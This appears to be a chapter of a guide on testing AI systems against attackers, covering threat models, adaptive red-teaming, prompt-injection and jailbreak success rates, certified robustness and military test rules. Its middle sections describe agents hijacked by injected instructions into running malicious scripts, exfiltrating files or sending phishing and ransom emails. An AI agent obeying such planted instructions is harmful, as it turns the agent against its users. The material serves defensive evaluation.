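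Attackers change their behaviour once a system is worth attacking. The wave of fraud at ID.me came when US states were paying out pandemic relief through checks like these. An attacker could also get a similar result without gradients by making random changes and keeping the best ones, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. Attacks also take less and less skill. Ghosh's team use AI agents to discover attacks on other agents, and criminals can do the same. A defence therefore has to face methods that nobody has used yet, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued after breaking seven of nine defences newly accepted at a leading conference.

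Comparing costs settles part of the dispute. Hardening a model against attack usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) work out when that trade is worthwhile. If a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks and every error costs the same, the hardened version must be at least 94.05% accurate. They conclude that most companies should not harden their models, but concede that a successful fraud may cost far more than an ordinary mistake and that models which face customers are likelier targets. Their general advice does not carry over to the invented bank. With the bank's figures (one attacker in 1,000, 60% of them successful, each success 1,000 times as costly as an ordinary error), the hardened version would break even at only 69% accuracy, if it did equally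 well on customers and attackers.

The specification should therefore describe a realistic attacker and a white-box attacker, who knows how the system works. Tests with the realistic attacker help the bank estimate its losses, and tests with the white-box attacker show how much of the bank's safety depends on keeping the system's workings secret. To describe the realistic attacker, evaluators can borrow the approach of *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), which surveyed 271 people working with AI and compared the access that research attacks assume with the access available in industry.

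### Ranking threats by feasibility

A complete list of threats is usually too long to test, so teams rank them. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automate the ranking. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about one particular attacker, with answers scaled from 0 to 1. For each attack, the software multiplies the answers for all the conditions the attack requires. It then puts the products on a logarithmic scale and stretches them so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. Multiplying this feasibility by the success rate in published papers gives a likelihood, which the software works out separately for digital and physical versions of the attack and then combines:

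$$L = 1 - (1 - L_{\text{digital}})(1 - L_{\text{physical}})$$

The risk score is $10 \times L \times I$, where $L$ is the combined likelihood and $I$ is the impact. Suppose a mask attack has a digital likelihood of 0.4 and a physical likelihood of 0.1, which gives an $L$ of 0.46. If its impact is 0.9, its risk score is 4.1 out of 10.

The printed formula for impact, however, gives 0.1 instead of 0.9. It multiplies together $(1 - s)$ for every kind of harm, where $s$ is the severity, so a harm of severity 0.9 scores about 0.5 and one of the greatest possible severity scores zero. According to the text, impact rises with severity, so the intended formula is probably one minus that product. Anyone who codes the method from the paper needs to correct the formula first.

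Other problems would remain after the correction. The software rescales feasibility within each system, so the easiest attack on even a very well-defended system gets a feasibility of 1. Scores from two systems are therefore not comparable, although Shapira and colleagues compare them. The success rates come from academic papers, so the gap that Apruzzese's team described also affects the ranking. A language model extracted these rates, with an average accuracy of 0.8 on the 50 records that the researchers checked by hand. The method also counts the success rate twice when it updates a score after a defence. In the paper's example, an attack that scores 6.0 and succeeds 30% of the time after the defence drops to 1.8. But the 6.0 already includes the original success rate. If that was 60%, the new score should be 3.0.

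The researchers tried the method on six working systems, and three experts rated its accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. The experts had seen the rankings before rating them, and nobody compared the rankings with an independent expert list or with later attacks. The experts did notice that the questionnaire lacked a question about the number of queries, which belongs in the attempts field of a threat model. The questionnaire is a good way to avoid forgetting a threat, and its ranking is a reasonable starting point for discussion, but the evidence does not justify scoring threats to a decimal place or dropping one because it scored 2.7.

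### A specification for the identity check

For the invented bank, a short threat model could look like this.

| Field | Realistic attacker | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Open an account in a stolen name and move money out within a week | The same |
| Knowledge | What any customer can see, plus tips from forums | The model, its threshold and all defences |
| Access | Own phone; sees only "accept" or "reject" | Also has a copy of the system to practise on |
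| Attempts | 5 for each of 40 stolen passports, 200 in all | 200 live, unlimited on the copy |
| Budget | $100 per passport and two weeks of work | $20,000 and three months of work |
| Adapts? | After every rejection | After every rejection, and to each new defence |

The test uses the surroundings in the earlier table, and the worst-case attacker may choose any value marked "yes". The users to recruit include people who have never done such a check, people in a hurry, people who cover part of their face, and pairs of relatives who look alike. For each group, the bank records whether it wants the person to pass, fail or reach a member of staff.

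The specification also records which attacks the team excluded and why. The team excluded poisoning because the bank does not retrain the system on customers' pictures, and prompt injection because no language model processes the documents. If either fact changes, the team has to reconsider that exclusion.

### Common mistakes

Testers often give the attacker a single attempt. If a mask gets through 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. Real attempts are not independent, since a system may reject the same mask every time, but an attacker who adapts will switch to a different mask.

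Another mistake is to assume that a defence will stay secret. Raff's team describe how outsiders worked out the list of trusted files inside Cylance's antivirus product, which anyone could install at home, and then disguised malware with text copied from it. They also describe a face recognition company that exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service. At least one group of testers should know exactly how the defence works.

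Teams also drop threats for which no benchmark exists. Vassilev and colleagues list public benchmarks for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions) and for prompt injection against agents, but they also report a general lack of reliable benchmarks for defences against evasion and poisoning. Wigs, for example, have no standard score, but a tester can still buy ten and test the system with them. If there is no time, the specification should list wigs as untested.

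## Testing with inputs chosen by an attacker

Once testers have a threat model, they can start attacking the system. A single input that fools it proves that a weakness exists. To estimate how often attackers would succeed, testers need a fixed procedure, because choices about what to count and when to stop can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### The procedure

Testers first decide what counts as a success and which unit to count. For the invented identity check, the thief's goal in the threat model is an account from which they can move money, so a face match alone is not a success. The unit is easier to overlook. Suppose a red team borrows 40 volunteers' passports to stand in for stolen ones, makes up to five attempts with each, and moves on as soon as one works. It opens 24 usable accounts in 130 attempts. The attack success rate is 18% if the team counts attempts, 60%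 if it counts passports, and 100% if it counts campaigns, because its one campaign succeeded. The bank's loss calculation needs the rate per passport, because each stolen passport is one fraudulent applicant. Using 18% instead would underestimate fraud losses by more than two-thirds.

Next they measure the system without an attack. The result for ordinary customers, 98% in the invented example, is the baseline for judging how much a defence worsens the system's performance for them. As a control for the attack, they also test people who present somebody else's passport without trying to look like its owner. If the system accepts 8 of 40 such people, the red team's skill explains only 16 of its 24 successes. With an AI agent, testers can run the same task with harmless text in place of the attack. When Ghosh and colleagues tested NVIDIA's research assistant for security risks, they recorded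 about 2,600 attack runs without defences, the same number with them, and 200 harmless runs.

Testing with known attacks comes next because it is cheap. If the system fails, its developers can fix it before anyone pays experts to attack it. Passing proves little, because the developers may have prepared for those particular attacks.

The testers then receive a full description of the defences and try to defeat them, changing their method after each failure. They should develop attacks on one part of the test material and measure success on another. Otherwise, they may report an attack that works only on the cases they built it for. They should also decide in advance how much effort to put in and publish how much they actually put in, so that readers can judge how much reassurance a failed attempt offers. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, looked for ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's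 model Claude Fable 5.1 for 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the model's system card (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model). It found no universal method.

Testers repeat each attack as often as the threat model allows and log every outcome. They then report the attack success rate alongside the effect on ordinary users, because a system could block every attack by rejecting everyone. In the invented bank's case, suppose the company adds a defence that asks applicants for a second photograph. The costs below assume, as before, that one user in 1,000 is an attacker and that each fraud loses 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error.

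| Invented identity check | Errors on ordinary users | Passports that got an impostor in | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra defence | 2% | 24 of 40 | 0.62 |
| Defence, known attacks | 5% | 4 of 40 | 0.15 |
| Defence, after testers adapted | 5% | 16 of 40 | 0.45 |

A company that tested only the known attacks would believe it had prevented five-sixths of the fraud, when the better estimate is a third. Even that estimate is doubtful, because each test used 40 passports and the fall from 60% to 40% therefore has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. The defence may do nothing against attackers who adapt, but the extra errors on customers are certain enough to plan for.

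### How image classifiers taught testers to adapt

Researchers learned to distrust fixed tests after a series of defences for image classifiers failed. Many attacks on classifiers use the gradient to find the most damaging change to a picture. Around 2017, several teams published defences that these attacks could not beat. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found that these defences had mostly made the gradient useless to the attacker without fixing the classifier's weakness. One way around such a defence was to replace the step that hid the gradient with a smooth approximation and attack again.

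In their 2019 guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues asked researchers to state a precise threat model, attack their own defence with full knowledge of how it works, report the model's accuracy when it is not under attack, and release their code. They also gave checks that can expose a faulty test. For example, if testers may change a picture without limit, the attack should succeed every time, because they could replace the whole picture. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. An attacker who can see inside the model should also do at least as well as one who cannot.

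The problem continued after the guide was published. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The developers of those defences had tried adaptive attacks, but incompletely. No single automatic attack would have worked against all 13. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

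A developer who tests a defence has an incentive to stop once the attacks stop working, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the defence is strong or the tester gave up too soon. Giving the job to people who gain from breaking the defence, such as contestants competing for a prize, helps more than any checklist.

### The agent-hijacking evaluation of January 2025

The effect of adaptation is easiest to see when only the attacks change. NIST's AI safety institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran such a test on AI agents. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, in which the agent obeys instructions that an attacker has left in an email, file or website.

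CAISI's staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking) and gives the agent tools to act in each. Every scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious one from the attacker, known as the injection task. The attacker has hijacked the agent if it completes the injection task. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which was among the models most resistant to such attacks in AgentDojo's results.

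Before relying on the environment, the staff spent several days fixing bugs in the standard scenarios and adding injection tasks for three dangers that AgentDojo had not covered: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, copying out the user's data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent often followed the injected instructions in all three kinds of task.

The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace setting and tested them on the rest, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The comparison is fair because both figures are for the best attack in their group and the red team had not practised on the tasks used for scoring. The new attacks also worked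 in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about where a company has deployed its agent.

CAISI also broke the results down by task. Five injection tasks had an average success rate of 57%:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- forwarding a login code to a stranger
- sending a tailored phishing email to everyone the user would meet that day
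- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

Some attacks succeeded far more often than the average and others far less. The script task combined a high success rate with serious consequences, because running a program on the user's computer makes other attacks possible. Data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because one success would do great damage. An average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom, so a developer could improve the score by blocking only the email, without making anyone safer.

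Most test environments, including AgentDojo, run each attack once. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on five tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so none of these percentages describes a current agent. The gap between 11% and 81% is still a useful warning, because someone who saw only the first figure could not have guessed the second.

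### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

The rise to 80% is smaller than the earlier formula for independent attempts predicts. That formula, $1 - (1 - p)^k$, gives the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$. With $p$ at 57%, all 25 attempts would fail in fewer than one case in a billion. In CAISI's test, they apparently all failed in about a fifth of cases, so the agent must have been nearly immune in some cases and very vulnerable in others.

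An average success rate per attempt cannot distinguish these situations. In the table, attacks on both hypothetical systems succeed 1% of the time on the first attempt. Every target in system A is equally vulnerable, while in system B one target in ten is vulnerable, with a 10% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are immune.

| Attempts on each target | System A: targets broken | System B: targets broken |
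|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% |

An attacker who wants to break into one particular account will prefer system A, where repeated attempts eventually succeed. For an attacker who will accept any account, the two systems are equally good, because one attempt on each of 100 targets has a 63% chance of at least one success in either system. Email suits this second kind of attacker. Testers therefore need to measure both repeated attacks on the same target and attacks spread over many targets, and report both results.

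If a red team makes 300 attempts and none works, the true success rate could still be just under 1%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, found by solving $(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05$ for $p$. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. So even if all 200 harmless runs in Ghosh's test had gone well, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1.5%.

The 1% bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and only if the 300 attempts are independent draws. If the team ran ten attacks 30 times each, and each attack either always works against this system or never works, it has only ten independent observations and the bound rises to 26%. No such calculation covers an attack that the team didn't think of. The 11% in CAISI's first round, for example, was a good estimate only for the old attacks.

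### Prompt-injection figures from 2026

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in some detail, and the better reports separate results by the number of attempts and the kind of work the agent was doing. For example, VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts when the agent was coding. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the last figure to 57.1%. The simple formula would again have predicted near-certain success long before the 200th attempt.

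Later models did better. In the June results for coding, with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts per scenario, Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Again, a buyer needs to know whether these are percentages of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and every scenario is equally vulnerable, an attacker with 200 tries has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the agent is very hard to hijack.

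OpenAI's models resist direct injection much more reliably than indirect injection. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT company ctsd, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) both report 99.99% resistance to direct injection. Indirect injection still works a few times in a hundred. It also matters more to most companies, because it needs no cooperation from the user. Cross cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user clicking on anything.

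| Model, month of figure (2026) | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Browser | 2.64% (0% in "auto mode") | *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* |
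| GPT-6 Astra, September | Indirect injection | 8.5% | ctsd |
| Claude Opus 5, September | Indirect injection | 4.8% | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

Testing only a product's main model can miss most of the product's failures, as the tests for Fable 5.1 show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that a classifier can block a request and have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Anthropic included this fallback in its prompt-injection tests because users will encounter it in the products. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on the browser agent were against a fallback model, as was every successful attack in the coding test. The commentary suggests letting users turn the fallback off so that the task fails instead, which would be safer but less convenient.

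The same commentary goes too far in calling prompt injection close to solved and in considering it safe in practice to assume that nobody will hijack one's agents. Its author concedes that a 0.1% failure rate is very different from zero if someone tries a thousand times. At that rate, a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. The 0% in auto mode does not rule out a small failure rate either. If the 2.64% is a share of attempts, the 29 successes came from about 1,100 attempts, and zero successes in another 1,100 would still be consistent with a true success rate of nearly 0.3% for the attacks tested.

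Outside tests support the view that models have improved, but not the stronger claim. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate seen until then on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. The September card describes the 5.1 version as Anthropic's most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Version 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1 in November and has its own card, which thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

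Gray Swan has also run a public contest, which it analysed with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. A single success is easy to achieve with an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, because even an attack that works once in 10,000 tries would probably succeed at least once.

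Many more attacks worked on some of the models than on others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that beat the robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A tester who reuses known attacks should therefore take them from the most robust system that anyone has broken, because surviving attacks that worked on a weak system is little evidence of robustness.

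### Comparing attack success rates across studies

A table like the one above does not by itself show that GPT-6 Sol is safer than GPT-6 Astra, or that Fable 5.1 is worse than Fable 5. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when such conclusions hold. An attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, and two rates are comparable if their underlying probabilities mean the same thing and each study measured its own accurately. A larger sample does not help meet either condition. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be misleading however many patients took part, and the researchers found comparisons of this kind in well-known work on jailbreaks.

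A 2023 study reported that its new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an established method. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the established method generated only one. If each response had just a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the 58-point gap might have very little to do with the quality of the new method.

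The researchers then repeated part of the experiment on two versions of the Llama 2 model. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings that controlled how varied the model's answers were. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the answers became more varied, because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. Changing a setting in a real model thus produced the difference between systems A and B in the earlier table.

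They also gave Llama 2 the 160 harmful requests from another study, 50 times each, with no attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was scored as harmful. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had reached 88%. The two studies scored answers slightly differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but most of that method's apparent success could have come from asking repeatedly. Anyone who reports the best of many attempts should also try the unmodified request the same number of times.

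A high success rate is weak evidence about safety if the requests are badly chosen. Chouldechova's team reviewed ten requests in that collection that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two would not, and the other seven were debatable.

Errors in scoring can also create a difference between equally safe systems. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, and let the judge, usually another language model, recognise a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly count a share $f$ of failures as successes. The expected measured rate is

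$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha).$$

Chouldechova's team give an example in which both systems truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens, for instance, if the judge has $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$ on one system's answers but $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the other's. Testers who check a sample of verdicts by hand for each system can estimate $t$ and $f$ and work backwards:

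$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f}.$$

Both systems then score 50%. This problem occurs in practice. Other researchers had noticed that their judges often misclassified a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

If two studies differ only in the number of attempts, and the one with more attempts logged each result, a reader can put them on the same footing. For a target on which $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in a smaller number $k$ is

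$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of 25 attempts succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 37%. This method doesn't work with a published average, or if the attackers learned from their earlier failures.

Digital Applied's figures of 0.41% and 2.09% can be used to compare Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 if the testers worked equally hard to adapt their attacks to each. The 0.41% was for coding and the 2.64% was for browsing, so the difference does not show that Anthropic's agents became worse between June and September. The gap between the two OpenAI models cannot be interpreted unless the attacks, number of attempts and safeguards were the same. Gray Swan's contest comes closest to a fair ranking because the same pool of attackers faced all 13 models, though they could choose which models to spend their time on.

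A red team's work can still be useful when its results can't be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that many red teams only want to find out what can go wrong, and one good example is useful for that even without a percentage.

### What certified robustness proves

None of these tests can prove that no attack exists. Certified robustness is an attempt to supply that proof. For a given input, a certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the system's answer. It covers every member of the set $S$ in the earlier formula for worst-case accuracy, including attacks that nobody has invented.

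A widely used method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. A slight change to the picture barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If at least a share $p$ of the copies agree and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer is safe against any change smaller than

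$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is 0.58. In practice the system estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee carries a small stated chance of error.

The limit $R$ is tiny compared with the changes a physical object can make to an image. Suppose an impostor at the invented bank wears patterned glasses that cover 5,000 pixels of the photograph and change each pixel's three colour values by 0.3. The size of that change is $0.3 \times \sqrt{15{,}000}$, or about 37. This is more than 60 times the certified limit, so the certificate is still true but does not cover the attack.

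A certified answer can still be wrong. If the system mistakes an impostor for the passport's owner in 99% of the noisy copies, it can certify the mistake. Evaluators therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the answer is both correct and certified at a given limit. Cohen's team reached 49% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for changes smaller than 0.5. The noise tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, and classifying so many copies takes time.

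Certificates and attacks are most useful together, because for the same system and limit they give a lower and an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If a hypothetical classifier has a certified accuracy of 49% and the strongest attack leaves it right on 60% of the same pictures, its worst-case accuracy on those pictures is between 49% and 60%. The range narrows as better attacks lower the upper bound and better proofs raise the lower one.

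Certification is less useful for agents that read text, because a certificate needs a limit on what the attacker may change, and someone who writes a web page can put any words on it. Developers can get a firmer guarantee by restricting what the agent is able to do. An agent without access to a payment tool can't send money through it, whatever it reads, though it also can't use the tool to pay the user's bills. Testers can check this restriction with ordinary software tests.

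## Testing under bad weather, jamming and physical tampering

To find out how well a camera works in fog or what a radar outputs when jammed, testers have to recreate those conditions, because ordinary software tests are of little use. The method depends on whether they are testing for weather, jamming or tampering.

Fog, rain and dirt on a lens degrade a sensor by chance, so testers can sample these conditions in proportion to how often they occur and add extra trials in the severe ones. An opponent can also degrade a sensor deliberately, by jamming a radio link, shining a laser into a camera or laying smoke. The system may lose the same information as it would in bad weather, but at a time that suits the opponent. Testers therefore measure performance under interference of varying strength and timing.

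An opponent can also deceive a sensor that works perfectly. A sticker on a road sign, a decoy tank or a false satellite-navigation signal supplies clear data that lead to the wrong answer. If a camera returns only grey, the system can detect that and fail safely, but a sharp picture of a fake sign gives no such warning. Testers therefore need to find out whether anything else in the system, such as a second sensor or a map, would contradict the picture.

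### Average performance and performance under jamming

Take a hypothetical detector that watches for drones near an airport. It spots 95% of them in clear air, 80% in fog and 70% when someone jams it. The air is clear and free of jamming in 90% of hours, fog takes up 8% and jamming 2%. If drones are equally likely to arrive at any hour, the share that the detector spots is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.08 \times 0.80 + 0.02 \times 0.70 = 0.933.$$

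The 2% figure for jamming doesn't apply to a smuggler who owns a jammer, because the smuggler switches it on before every flight. The detector then misses 30% of the drones, while the airport would expect it to miss 6.7% based on the average. A smuggler without a jammer can wait for fog, which raises the chance of getting a drone through from 5% to 20%.

The average is also a poor guide to what the developer should fix. Raising the clear-air figure from 95% to 97% lifts the average to 95.1%. Raising the jamming figure from 70% to 90% lifts it only to 93.7%, even though this change cuts the smuggler's chance of success by two-thirds.

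Random sampling would also measure performance under jamming poorly. Of 1,000 test flights spread evenly over a year, about 20 would fall in hours with jamming, so the 70% figure for jamming would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 300 flights in each condition, or 900 in all, the margin shrinks to about five points. Testers can report the three figures separately, and anyone who needs the average can calculate it by weighting them.

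### Simulations, test ranges and field trials

Testers can create these conditions on a computer, on a closed range or in the place where the system will operate. Each setting suits some tests better than others.

| Condition | Simulation | Test range | Field trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, dirt | Artificial weather at any density | Fog machines and sprinklers | Whatever weather arrives |
| Jamming, dazzling | Interference of any strength at any moment | Real transmitters and lasers, where the law allows | Only what opponents happen to do |
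| Decoys, altered signs | Thousands of candidate fakes | Printed or built fakes at real distances | Only fakes that somebody notices |
| What the setting tends to miss | Effects that nobody modelled | Traffic, clutter and normal speeds | Rare events and successful deceptions |

Simulation is cheap and safe, and testers always know the right answer. But a program that simulates fog by lowering an image's contrast leaves out the water on the lens and the glare around headlights. Testing on a range includes real optics and weather effects but allows far fewer trials. Many countries ban unlicensed jamming, so civilian testers often feed interference in through a cable or work in a shielded room, where there are no buildings to reflect the signal.

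Field trials include everything that the other settings leave out, but only if it happens during the trial. In a 100-hour trial of the hypothetical drone detector, testers would expect two hours of jamming. If each hour were independent, they would have a 13% chance of seeing none. Jamming tends to come in bursts, so the real chance is higher. Testers may also never learn that a drone got past the detector. Military opponents also have good reason to save their best methods for a war.

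The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends extensive simulation and "live, virtual, and constructive" testing. In live tests, real people operate real equipment. In virtual tests, real people operate simulated equipment, and in constructive tests the people are simulated too. Testers can combine these, for example by feeding a real radar simulated echoes of a drone swarm that would be too dangerous to fly. The guidebook also covers adversarial testing and automated searches for the boundaries at which a system's behaviour changes.

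A sensible order is to search for bad conditions in simulation, confirm the worst of them on a test range, and use the field trial to check the simulation. If the simulation predicts that a drone detector will spot 85% of drones in light fog, but it spots only 65% in the field, nobody should rely on the simulation's prediction for dense fog.

### Testing combinations of conditions

Conditions also occur together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors, such as light, rain and speed, at three levels each give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Besides the number of variables, it cites unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small input changes, which make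 it hard to generalise from one test to another.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of trials. In its simplest form, pairwise testing, testers choose a small set of tests in which every pair of levels occurs at least once. They are assuming that most failures need only one or two conditions to coincide. With three factors at two levels each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Air | Radio | Light |
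|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | No jamming | Day |
| 2 | Clear | Jamming | Night |
| 3 | Fog | No jamming | Night |
| 4 | Fog | Jamming | Day |

The saving is much larger with ten factors. They form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so the tests have to cover 405 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least nine tests are needed. Software can find a set of fewer than 20 tests that covers all 405.

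The small table also shows that pairwise testing can miss three-way combinations. It includes fog with jamming, fog at night and jamming at night, but never all three together. Ten factors with three levels each have 3,240 three-way combinations. Nineteen tests can cover at most 2,280 of them, leaving at least 960 untested. Covering them all takes at least 27 tests, and usually more.

Even tests that cover every chosen combination leave other gaps. A camera may fail only at a sun angle between two of the chosen levels, or because of a factor that nobody listed. The order of events can also matter, as when jamming starts just after the system has switched from its camera to its radar. A single trial also can't measure a failure rate, since a system that fails 30% of the time in some combination has a 70% chance of passing one trial of it. Pairwise testing is a good first screen for weather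 and faults. If the system will face an opponent, testers should spend the rest of their budget on conditions close to those that produced the worst results, and on repeating the trials that produced them.

### What the US military requires

Combinatorial testing is one of the techniques named in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines how well it survives attack and, for weapons, how much damage it does. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and appears to still be in force. The department, which now goes by the name Department of War, lists it with no amendments in *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which records changes to other manuals as late as July 2026.

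The manual separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers so that both groups evaluate the model consistently. The testers withhold the fourth, an independent test set that must not contain any item from the other three. It must include "out-of-distribution samples", examples unlike the training data, to show how well the system works when conditions change. It also allows for spurious or erroneous inputs, and testers are supposed to enlarge it over time.

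As with NIST's secret test data, withholding the test set does not guarantee that it contains the right kinds of fog and camouflage, because the testers still have to think of conditions the model has not seen. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real environment. These measurements would at least reveal a test set that repeats the training conditions.

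These rules require testers to evaluate the model both alone and together with the rest of the system and the people who operate it. Testers consider whether the model performs worse when engineers compress it to run on a vehicle's own computer, and what its errors would lead to. They also assess whether users can predict what the system will do outside its expected performance envelope. For the drone detector, they would test whether the operator notices that fog has made the screen unreliable.

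The manual requires live-fire testing to include "counter-AI techniques". It lists data poisoning, evasion, interrogation (querying a system to obtain information) and extraction, and tells testers to treat the sensors as part of what an opponent can attack. This puts deliberate attacks in the same evaluation as performance, unlike the NIST framework. But the manual sets no minimum strength or number of attacks, so a programme could meet the requirement with a few weak ones unless its test plan specifies more.

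The manual's glossary defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions "over a specific dataset". By that definition, the drone detector's accuracy could be 95%, 93.3% or 70%, depending on the data. Elsewhere the manual uses the word for how often the whole system performs its tasks correctly. To interpret "accuracy" in a military test report, a reader needs to know which meaning applies and under what conditions the testers measured it.

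The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, though both are to be added when test procedures mature. It therefore has no procedure for testing the language-model agents in the previous section or a drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

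Some of these requirements address problems that a National Academies committee had described a year earlier in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing for the US Air Force. The committee's term "AI corruption" covers both deliberate and unintentional causes, from someone destroying a sensor to heavy rain or fog distorting its readings. The committee warned that a model trained without data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold, and that models cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs. This failure of recognition undermines safe failure, because a system that does not detect unfamiliar conditions has nothing to trigger a stop.

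The committee also doubted much of the research on attacks. It found that researchers usually assumed an attacker had unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary security would prevent, and that benchmark data sets are "inadequate for simulating operational attacks". Defences built against known attacks did not work against new ones, and greater robustness often reduced performance. Little was known about how attacks affect people and AI systems working together.

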